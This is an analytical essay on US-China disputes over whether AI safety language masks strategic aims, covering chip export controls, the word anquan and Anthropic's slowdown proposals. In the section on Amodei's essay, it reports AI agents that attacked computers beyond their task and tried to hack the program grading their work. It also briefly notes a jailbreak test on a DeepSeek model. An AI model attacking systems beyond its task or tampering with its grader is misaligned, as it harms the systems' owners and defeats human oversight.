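# US and Chinese suspicions that AI safety language hides strategic aims

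## The two accusations and how to test them

The United States and China, the world's leaders in artificial intelligence, have begun government talks about its dangers, but they dispute each other's motives. Chinese officials and state media say that American warnings about AI are meant to justify trade restrictions and keep China behind. American officials and Western analysts say that China's proposals for governing AI are meant to spread its influence, and that its idea of safety includes censorship. If either accusation is right, the two governments will find it hard to agree on AI safety and even harder to trust any agreement they reach.

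Four terms recur in this dispute. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass harm, for example through biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the set changes every few months. Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell, ship or share listed goods, software or technology abroad. The best-known are American controls on advanced chips, which companies need to train frontier models. Linkage means making progress in one negotiation depend on concessions in another, as when a government will discuss AI safety only if it can also buy chips. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the Chinese side of this problem by asking what cooperation on frontier safety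 would consist of if Washington wants it while restricting China's access to computing power.

The Chinese accusation is strongest when it rests on what Americans themselves propose. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down for the sake of safety. He also asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and expected his measures to "widen America's lead significantly". *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), published in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, picked out that line. An editorial in the same newspaper called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". In Chinese usage, containment means a deliberate US policy of holding back China's technological development. The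 reasoning behind the accusation is that if the danger is a technology that might escape everyone's control, there is no reason for the remedy to leave one country further ahead.

Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the point without Cold War vocabulary. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao (2026) warns that security arguments can become "tools of exclusion" when governments use standards and controls mainly to raise barriers against latecomers. Xiao does not deny the dangers, and thinks dialogue on military AI has become more urgent.

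The Western accusation combines a charge about diplomacy with one about censorship. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, write that Chinese rules have so far treated model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". They also worry that if other countries adopt Chinese standards, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models and American companies will face higher costs. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, expects Beijing to build agreement there among friendly states and then take it to the United Nations.

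### Who can commit a government

Much of the quarrel is between people who lack the authority to make commitments. In China, a foreign ministry spokesperson states the government's position, and the ministry represents the country in AI talks. But it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the bodies that run AI policy at home, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has more leverage because it administers export controls, though the state planning commission can step in on sensitive cases. MOFCOM therefore had the means to retaliate when its spokesperson accused Washington of "AI hegemony" in July 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

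After Amodei's essay, an editorial in the *Global Times* used the phrase "Cold War playbook". The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fearmongering" and said that all parties should work together on AI. The editorial does not have the force of government policy, and quoting it as Beijing's policy overstates what Beijing has said.

In the United States, the president can bind federal agencies by executive order, and the Commerce Department binds exporters through its licensing rules. Members of Congress can bind others only by passing a law. The House Select Committee on China (2026) published praise for tighter chip rules from its chair, John Moolenaar, but he does not write those rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but companies submit their models voluntarily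 and CAISI cannot block a release.

AI companies can make commitments only for themselves, not for their governments. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Donald Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". So whatever the essay reveals about Anthropic, it was not American policy. Think tanks are even further from government policy. Basu wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, which takes no institutional position on policy.

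Officials of the same administration can differ in emphasis. New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. A few months later, a State Department official also opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). A Chinese diplomat could fairly read the two statements as either a refusal or an opening.

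### One Chinese word for safety and security

Some of the mistrust can arise without bad faith on either side. Chinese technical and official language uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". The computer scientist Xingyu Zhao of Wuhan University thinks this does real damage even among engineers. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "Not all *anquan* is the same"), borrows a short distinction in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system.

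In Zhao's example, the makers of a self-driving car argue that they have dealt with every hazardous situation they identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives the road. This security failure defeats the makers' safety argument. If the review papers call both safety and security problems *anquan*, the reviewers may check only the list of hazards and never ask who might attack the car, even though nobody involved has a political motive.

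In Chinese politics, *anquan* also covers the security of the state and of Communist Party rule. The term applies both to the content rules of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, and to tests for dangerous capabilities. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated as "AI safety and security" in the English version. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the pledge as evidence of a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards. Alex Colville disagreed in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), pointing out that ten of the signatories had helped with a standard that lists political offences first among its risks. This is good evidence that *anquan* includes political security, but it does not establish that the companies left out catastrophic risk,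 and they may well have meant both.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and official translators vary their choice from line to line. The English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), uses "safety" in the title and "security" in the first principle, where the Chinese has *anquan* in both places.

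Suppose an American negotiator proposes talks on "AI safety", thinking of models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The interpreter translates "safety" as *anquan*, and the Chinese negotiator agrees, thinking of those weapons but also of online material that might cause unrest. Both negotiators are sincere, but a year later the Chinese side brings a paper on harmful content, and the American concludes that safety was a cover for censorship. When the American refuses to discuss the paper, the Chinese negotiator concludes that Washington never wanted to talk about *anquan*.

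English usage has also shifted. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a change that is almost lost in Chinese, and CAISI was formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Xiao sees a wider turn in Washington from safety towards strategic competition. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) traces the divergence between the US and China through official texts from 2023 to 2025 by mapping which concepts occur together. AI appears in the American texts as a system for markets to optimise, and in the Chinese texts as part of the infrastructure through which the state manages society. This mapping cannot show whether any particular official is sincere.

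### Why benefit proves little

The fact that a measure helps its author doesn't prove that the stated reason for it is false, though critics on both sides often argue that it does. A company that makes smoke detectors gains from a law requiring them, but house fires still kill people, and the company's managers may want both more sales and fewer deaths.

Basu thinks China is seeking to influence AI governance in its own interest, much as the United States shaped the rules of the early internet to reflect democratic values and benefit Western companies. If that is right, mixed motives are normal for a leading power, and finding them should not be surprising.

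Safety and strategic motives can merge. Amodei believes that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world, so he sees an American lead as itself a safety measure. A Chinese official who counts Party rule as part of *anquan* would likewise see control of political content as a safety measure. Neither conceals the strategic aim. Moolenaar's statement on chips begins with "Winning the AI race" and does not mention catastrophic risk. When a speaker declares the aim this openly, the accusation that safety language hides it no longer applies, though people may still disagree about whether the aim is good.

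A safety claim that benefits the speaker still deserves a closer look. Even if the speaker is insincere, the risk they cite may be real.

### Four tests

One test is whether the measure fits the stated risk. A rule against AI-assisted biological weapons should cover every model that can give such help, whoever built it, and no others. Poor fit alone is weak evidence of a hidden strategic aim, because it may come from clumsy drafting. The evidence is stronger when the drafters have a better-fitting measure available and keep the worse one.

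One test is whether the country proposing limits accepts them itself. In July 2026 MOFCOM condemned the American habit of "politicizing" technology and trade. In October China proposed its own export curbs, including on AI, citing national security, as reported in PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). Washington rejects global governance of AI, while the administration promises in its AI Action Plan to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. A country can propose unequal limits honestly, for instance when one country has more dangerous technology to guard, but it should explain the difference.

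One way to test either accusation is to ask whether the party proposing a safety measure gives anything up by it. Chinese journalists applied this test to American companies in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), and wrote that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power and preparing new models. That is the right kind of evidence, but their conclusion, an "ulterior motive", goes further than it warrants. The same test applies to Beijing. Wong and Fedasiuk allow that its engagement on AI governance may have been "more performative than substantive".

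Another test is whether a government keeps its position when the strategic advantage changes. A government that praises open access to models while it is behind, and restricts access once it is ahead, was probably arguing from strategic interest. This is the hardest test to run, since advantage shifts slowly and a government may also change its position because the models have become more dangerous.

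These tests don't work on an accusation that nothing could disprove. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Chinese experts think Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who reject any moratorium are both trying to contain China. If going slower and going faster both count as containment, nothing the US does could be evidence against the charge. A Western analyst who treats Chinese refusals to talk as hostile and Chinese offers to talk as insincere makes the same mistake.

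### Costly signals

The test of cost relies on costly signals, which are acts that someone without the professed aim would be unlikely to take because they would lose too much. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, how strongly such a signal supports sincerity depends on how many times more likely sincere actors are to send it than insincere ones.

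Imagine 200 governments, of which 100 sincerely want to reduce catastrophic risk and 100 only pretend to. An observer who knows nothing else about one of them should think it 50% likely to be sincere. Now suppose it states that AI must remain under human control. This statement is easy to make, so 95 of the sincere governments make it and so do 85 of the pretenders. Of the 180 that make it, 95 are sincere, or about 53%, so the statement should barely change the observer's estimate.

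Suppose instead that the government lets foreign experts inspect its most advanced models, which exposes secrets and may slow its own companies. If 60 of the sincere governments and 15 of the pretenders do this, then 60 of the 75 governments that allow inspections are sincere, and the observer's belief that this government is sincere rises to 80%.

| Act | Sincere actors who do it | Insincere actors who do it | Belief in sincerity if it happens | Belief if it does not |
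|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free statement | 95% | 85% | about 53% | 25% |
| Costly step | 60% | 15% | 80% | 32% |

The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured such rates for real governments. In the last column, the chance that a government is sincere drops to 32% if it declines the costly step. This is well short of proof that it is lying, because 40 of the 100 sincere governments also decline. They may fear espionage, or their security services may forbid the step.

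The result also depends on how much the official trusted the other government to begin with. An official who starts at 10% instead of 50% ends at about 11% after the statement that gave nothing up and only about 31% after the concession. Two observers can therefore reason correctly about the same concession and still disagree about whether to trust the government that made it.

An expensive act is evidence of sincerity only if pretenders would avoid it. American chip companies lose sales when Washington restricts exports to China, but this loss is weak evidence of sincere concern about safety, because a government that cared only about holding China back would accept it too.

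## US chip export controls and the Chinese charge of containment

Chip export controls are the strongest evidence for the Chinese accusation. Since October 2022 the United States has barred Chinese companies from buying its best AI chips, and senior American officials have openly said that they want a large lead. The accusation also includes the claim that talk of catastrophic risk serves to justify these controls, but the reasons that officials published with each rule give that claim little support. The limits on China began as a military measure. Catastrophic risk became a prominent official reason only in January 2025, in a rule that the Trump administration withdrew before companies had to comply with it.

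### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issues American export controls on chips. Its October 2022 rule required a licence to sell the most capable AI chips, or computers containing them, to anyone in China. It also covered equipment for making advanced chips. Officials were to review most applications for chips under a "presumption of denial", meaning they would refuse a licence unless there was a strong case for approval.

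The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) puts military use first among its reasons for the controls. It says China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare. It also cites weapons of mass destruction and the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

"Weapons of mass destruction" means something different in the 2022 rule than in a later one. In 2022, officials meant the Chinese state's own weapons, and feared that supercomputers would help its scientists simulate nuclear explosions and missile flights. They did not mention the danger that an AI model might help a terrorist make a pathogen or might escape human control. This is unsurprising, because OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to wide public attention, almost eight weeks after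 the rule came into force.

Officials gave a military reason for covering every Chinese buyer. Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, and the bureau wrote that this makes it harder to tell which items will end up in forbidden uses. Some of the bureau's older controls generally applied only when an American knew of such a use. It had also already listed 28 Chinese organisations by name, four of them over supercomputers it linked to nuclear weapons work.

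Three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a more ambitious aim. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that Washington had previously used a "sliding scale" and thought it enough to stay a couple of generations ahead, but must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. He also pointed to that year's restrictions on Russia as proof that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries".

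On paper, a control aimed at China's armed forces has achieved its purpose once they cannot get the chips they need. Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" is open-ended, because any Chinese advance in computing shortens the lead, including one that helps only hospitals or online shops. He was talking about national security, and a lead in chips clearly has military value. But a Chinese official who heard the speech in September had good reason to see the October rule as a way to pursue that goal.

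### How the rules catch a chip

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both computed fast and exchanged data fast with other chips. Both speeds matter because training large models takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded by designing chips for China with the same computing speed but slower connections. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the bureau now considers a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether the maker designed or marketed it for data centres.

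"Total processing performance" is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, so a chip that does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score either way.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's H100, which many companies have used to train frontier models, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to its data sheet, excluding the speedup from skipping zeros. Its score is therefore 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the threshold.

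A buyer could easily get round a single threshold by linking many small chips that each score below 4,800, so the bureau added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip that scores 1,600 or more also needs a licence if its density reaches 5.92. For a second tier of chips below these limits, a seller need only notify the bureau before shipping to China, and officials have 25 days to object. This tier covers chips that score at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more.

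Nvidia then made the H20 for the Chinese market. It reportedly performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a performance score of 148 × 16 = 2,368. Dividing that score by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. A chip can fall into the second tier in two ways. The H20 avoids one because its score is 32 points too low and the other because its density is 0.3 too low, so in 2023 Nvidia could sell it in China without even notifying the bureau.

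| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | Total processing performance | Performance density | Under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | about 2.9 | Free to sell |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | about 6.0 | Needs a licence |
| H100 and H200 | 989 | 15,824 | about 19.4 | Needs a licence |

Nvidia designed the A800 and other chips with slower connections to satisfy the 2022 rule. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has more memory, which the thresholds do not measure.

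The thresholds take no account of how carefully the buyer handles AI. A Chinese laboratory cannot get a licence by testing its models for dangerous abilities, while an American one can buy any number of H100s without testing anything. The bureau did not present the thresholds as protection against catastrophic risk, for which they would be poorly suited. When its officials mentioned "frontier" models in 2023, they were worried that the Chinese state would use them for purposes such as designing better weapons, guiding hypersonic missiles and launching cyber attacks. Near the start of the rule, they also cited a 2018 law under which national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science and technology, which gave Sullivan's aim of a lead a legal basis.

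### Catastrophic risk enters the rules

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended chip licensing to most of the world. It also introduced a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

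Officials now warned that AI could help "non-experts" make chemical or biological weapons at low cost by giving them instructions and solving problems. They also warned of powerful cyber operations. These are catastrophic risks in the ordinary sense, since anyone with a capable model could pose them, and a worldwide rule fits them better than one aimed at China. The bureau took its list of reasons from the intelligence agencies' 2024 threat assessment. The list still included military use and mass surveillance, but not loss of human control.

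In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn wrote that the "policy drivers" behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials. The new administration nevertheless withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. The 2022 and 2023 limits on chip sales to China stayed in force, as the law firm O'Melveny told its clients.

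The administration removed the rule in which catastrophic risk was most prominent, but kept the limits on China for their older military reasons. This is the best evidence of what those limits are based on, because it shows that they could stand without the argument about non-experts and biological weapons. Officials may still have thought the risk was real, since their stated objections were that the rule burdened American companies and offended friendly countries.

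The guidance that the bureau issued with the withdrawal looks more like containment than anything in the thresholds does. It warned that using certain Ascend chips, which the Chinese company Huawei designs, "risks violating U.S. export controls". Its legal reason was that Huawei had probably used controlled American technology to design or make them. Whatever the merits of that argument, a warning against using Chinese chips directly hurts a Chinese competitor and does nothing to keep American chips from China's armed forces.

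### Licences in exchange for revenue

In 2025 the Trump administration began to trade access to chips for money. It halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April and allowed them again three months later, as the technology writer Brooke Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia told investors in April that the government feared the chips would go into a Chinese supercomputer. The H20's performance score was 2,368 in both April and July, so new knowledge about the chip probably does not explain the reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese magnets. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

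In December 2025, after an October summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's score, to approved Chinese customers. The United States would receive 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the bureau replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The deal excluded Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips.

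A Taiwanese company makes the H200 in Taiwan. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the chips went to China through the United States, where the government could collect the 25% as an import tariff. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes how this angered critics of China who wanted to deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power and preserve the American lead.

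A payment to the Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful for designing nuclear weapons. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. A 25% share of that would be $600 million, which is small compared with the military threat the bureau described in 2022. So the officials who approved the sales either no longer believed in that threat, at least for this chip, or accepted it in return for something else.

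Both are possible without bad faith. Officials may have judged that the H200 was too old to matter because newer American chips were well ahead of it, in which case the fee was simply extra income. Others saw a strategic benefit in selling. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which would leave Huawei with fewer customers. This was an attempt to hold back a Chinese industry by selling chips instead of withholding them, and Lutnick did not present it as a safety measure.

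The fee also removes what little value the controls had as a costly signal. A government that takes a quarter of every sale has a financial reason to approve licences, so an outsider can no longer tell whether it approved one because the chip was safe to sell or because it wanted the money. This does not show that the Biden officials who wrote the 2022 rule were insincere about China's military, since they had left office before Trump's officials made the deals.

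### The limits in December 2026

One large gap in the controls remained for years. Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could still rent time on them in data centres abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The bureau knew about this in 2023, when it asked cloud companies how it might regulate the practice.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to require licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the formal rule to 19 November and reports that companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access.

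The timing can be explained without concern about AI catastrophes. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal involving a former executive of a company under investigation over chip smuggling to China. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. Trump was also preparing to meet Xi, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) noted, and the two governments bargain over chips.

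By then the H200 deal had stalled as well. On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China but gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, but that Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

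PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) described the argument in Washington over whether the controls were strict enough. The day before Huang began hearings in Congress, Nvidia promised to make companies that rent out its chips verify their users' identities and locations, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

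### What Beijing says about the controls

The day after the first rule came into force, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the United States was abusing export controls to maintain its "sci-tech hegemony". In December 2022 China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security too far. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to judge national security issues. In January 2025 MOFCOM accused the United States of overstretching national security again with the AI Diffusion Rule.

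These statements are about the phrase "national security", which the bureau used. The Chinese term for national security, *guojia anquan*, contains *anquan*, the same word Chinese speakers use for the "safety" in AI safety. For years Chinese officials had been telling their public that Washington stretches the meaning of *anquan* to justify trade restrictions. When Americans began to warn about AI *anquan*, a Chinese listener could easily take the warnings as another excuse for such restrictions.

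Xiao makes a more careful complaint, about controls that mainly raise barriers against latecomers. It allows that a control can address a real danger and still go too far. The 2022 and 2023 rules do raise such barriers, but whether that is their main purpose depends on how much of the military reasoning one accepts.

### Containment, with or without a safety argument

The Chinese charge is that the United States is deliberately holding back Chinese AI and that warnings of catastrophe hide this. There is good evidence for the first claim. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, wanted the largest possible lead. In the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it intended to limit China's ability to "further develop AI" for uses contrary to American interests. The qualification about uses means little in practice because the licence requirement covers every buyer in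 China.

Defenders answer that the controls are broad because the same chip can run a hospital's software or a missile simulation, and officials in Washington cannot check which. In a speech at the Brookings Institution in April 2023, Sullivan called the measures "tailored" and denied that they amounted to a "technology blockade". The rules give this some support. The 2023 thresholds leave out chips scoring below 4,800 that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, so ordinary gaming hardware can still go to China. A government trying to hold back the whole Chinese technology industry would have had no reason to make that exception.

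The H200 sales are harder to explain as containment. If Washington wanted to keep Chinese AI as far behind as possible, it would hardly have offered ten leading Chinese companies a chip that scores three times the main threshold. The simplest explanation is that American policy changed. Biden's officials sought a lead by denying China chips, while Trump's tried for a time to combine a lead with income from sales and Chinese dependence on American suppliers. "Containment" describes the policy of 2022 and 2023 fairly well, but American policy has been too inconsistent for the word to fit the whole period.

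The claim that safety language hides a strategic aim is much weaker, because American officials stated that aim openly from the start. On 14 September 2026 the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", yet his administration kept the limits on chips for China. People at the Commerce Department may take the risk more seriously than he does, but his administration is not using the danger as its main excuse for the limits when he publicly dismisses it.

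Catastrophic-risk arguments can still help to keep the controls in place. Amodei asked for tighter limits on chips in an essay about slowing AI down for safety, and members of Congress who already favour controls can easily use the same reasoning. Chinese critics therefore have some reason to be suspicious when safety and chip controls are raised together. Their claim that the controls depend on safety arguments is weaker, because the controls came first and outlasted the rule that relied most on those arguments.

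Both countries do poorly on the reciprocity test. Washington has never limited how many advanced chips its own companies may use, although a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be as dangerous in California as in Hangzhou. The lack of a domestic limit fits the military reasoning, which treats chips held by American companies as no threat, and is one more sign that catastrophic risk did not shape the rules. Beijing's draft controls on its own AI exports are just as inconsistent with its complaints about Washington.

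### How far the controls slowed China

Chinese developers' complaints suggest that the controls have done real harm. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese publication in a July 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well an American policy was working.

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time on many tests. The H800 was another chip that Nvidia had designed around the 2022 rule. It matched the H100's computing speed on 16-bit numbers but had slower connections between chips, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to compensate. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until the 2023 thresholds covered it, so V3 is good evidence that the 2022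 rule had a loophole but weak evidence about the stricter rule that followed. Opponents of the controls went too far when they took V3 as proof that the controls had failed.

Smuggling also weakens the controls. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has data showing that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If each chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million H100-class chips. The controls have clearly not cut China off from these chips, but they may have made computing power more expensive and less reliable, since buyers of smuggled chips pay a middleman and get no support from Nvidia.

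Renting computers abroad probably mattered too. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November 2026 rule. If Chinese customers placed most of those orders, they had been relying heavily on computers abroad, and the earlier controls had limited their work less than the ban on sales suggests. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond by training models at home and running them overseas.

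The controls could also leave China with a stronger chip industry, even if they slow its AI for several years. Every year without American chips gives Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei and to write their software for its products. Huang has long argued that leaving the Chinese market to others is "a disservice to our country", and although Nvidia profits from sales there, his concern is reasonable.

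Beijing was responsible for part of China's shortage of computing power at the end of 2026, because it would not let in chips that Washington had licensed. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November 2026, nearly five times the number of chips that DeepSeek used for V3, and they wanted more because demand for AI was growing. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have met much of that demand.

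## Anthropic's call to slow AI development and Beijing's reply

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that AI companies were moving too fast to stay in control of what they built, and also asked Washington to slow China down. The essay is a better example of safety language used against China than the chip controls, which the US government defended mainly on military grounds.

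### What Amodei proposed

One of the two reasons Amodei (2026) gave for slowing down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei thought this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that it could become too fast for people to understand and control the results.

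The other reason was an accident involving OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally disobedient but more capable swarm could take over the internet. He added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

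He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, for which they would need legal help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

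Amodei said American companies should slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese projects allows, a condition quoted as "limited by the lead" in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). To protect that lead, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that he also wanted Washington to act against smuggling and against remote access to data centres outside China. He called for tighter security at AI companies and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs.

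Amodei wanted China behind for a safety reason as well as a military one. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he wrote that Chinese projects would run alignment risks (that an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend), which "US companies are carefully preventing". The rest of the essay undercuts this claim, since the accident that alarmed him happened at an American company.

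### The same demands in May

Anthropic had been asking for the measures against China long before it asked anyone to slow down. In December 2025 Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on the company's behalf that chips and the tools to make them were the most important factor Washington could control in keeping China behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from 14 May, compared a future in which the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028 with a worse one in which Chinese models are nearly level and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI. To reach the better future, Anthropic asked Washington to act on smuggling, foreign data centres, chipmaking equipment and distillation.

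Two more texts followed in June. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) covers an Anthropic report proposing that leading laboratories in several countries pause together. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) covers an essay by Amodei on AI policy. Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic again urged tighter export controls, saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation.

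| Date in 2026 | Text | What it proposed on the pace of AI | What it proposed on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* | Faster adoption of AI in democracies | Tighter controls and a lead of 12–24 months |
| 4 June | *When AI Builds Itself* | A joint pause, if laboratories can verify it | Chinese laboratories would have to take part |
| 11 June | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Compulsory testing, with government power to block a model | Tighter chip controls, coordinated with allies |
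| 12 September | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | A slowdown no longer than the American lead | Tighter controls, with cooperation as the last step |

In May, Anthropic wanted the same China measures without a slowdown, so it cannot have devised them for the sake of the slowdown, which supports the Chinese critics. But the May paper already contained a safety argument for a US lead. Anthropic wrote that if the two countries were nearly level, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate.

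The paper also gave evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When CAISI, the US government's testing centre, used a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is a good reason to want Chinese laboratories to test more, but a ban on chips gives them no incentive to do so. Offering chips in return for testing might, but Anthropic did not propose this.

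### Replies from Beijing

The Chinese government's direct reply was a brief foreign ministry warning against "fearmongering", which ABC News reported on 14 September. The ministry complained about hostility but did not address whether AI companies should slow down.

Some coverage wrongly reported a second official reply. Stan wrote that China's commerce ministry had called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" in AI. But Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) dates the ministry's statement to 9 September, three days before the essay. The ministry was answering American security agencies that had accused Chinese companies of distillation. In the longer Chinese text, its spokesperson also accused Washington of tying the interests of individual companies to national security, and criticised unnamed American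 AI companies for unfair regional restrictions in their user agreements. The ministry may well have had Anthropic in mind, since its user agreements contain such restrictions.

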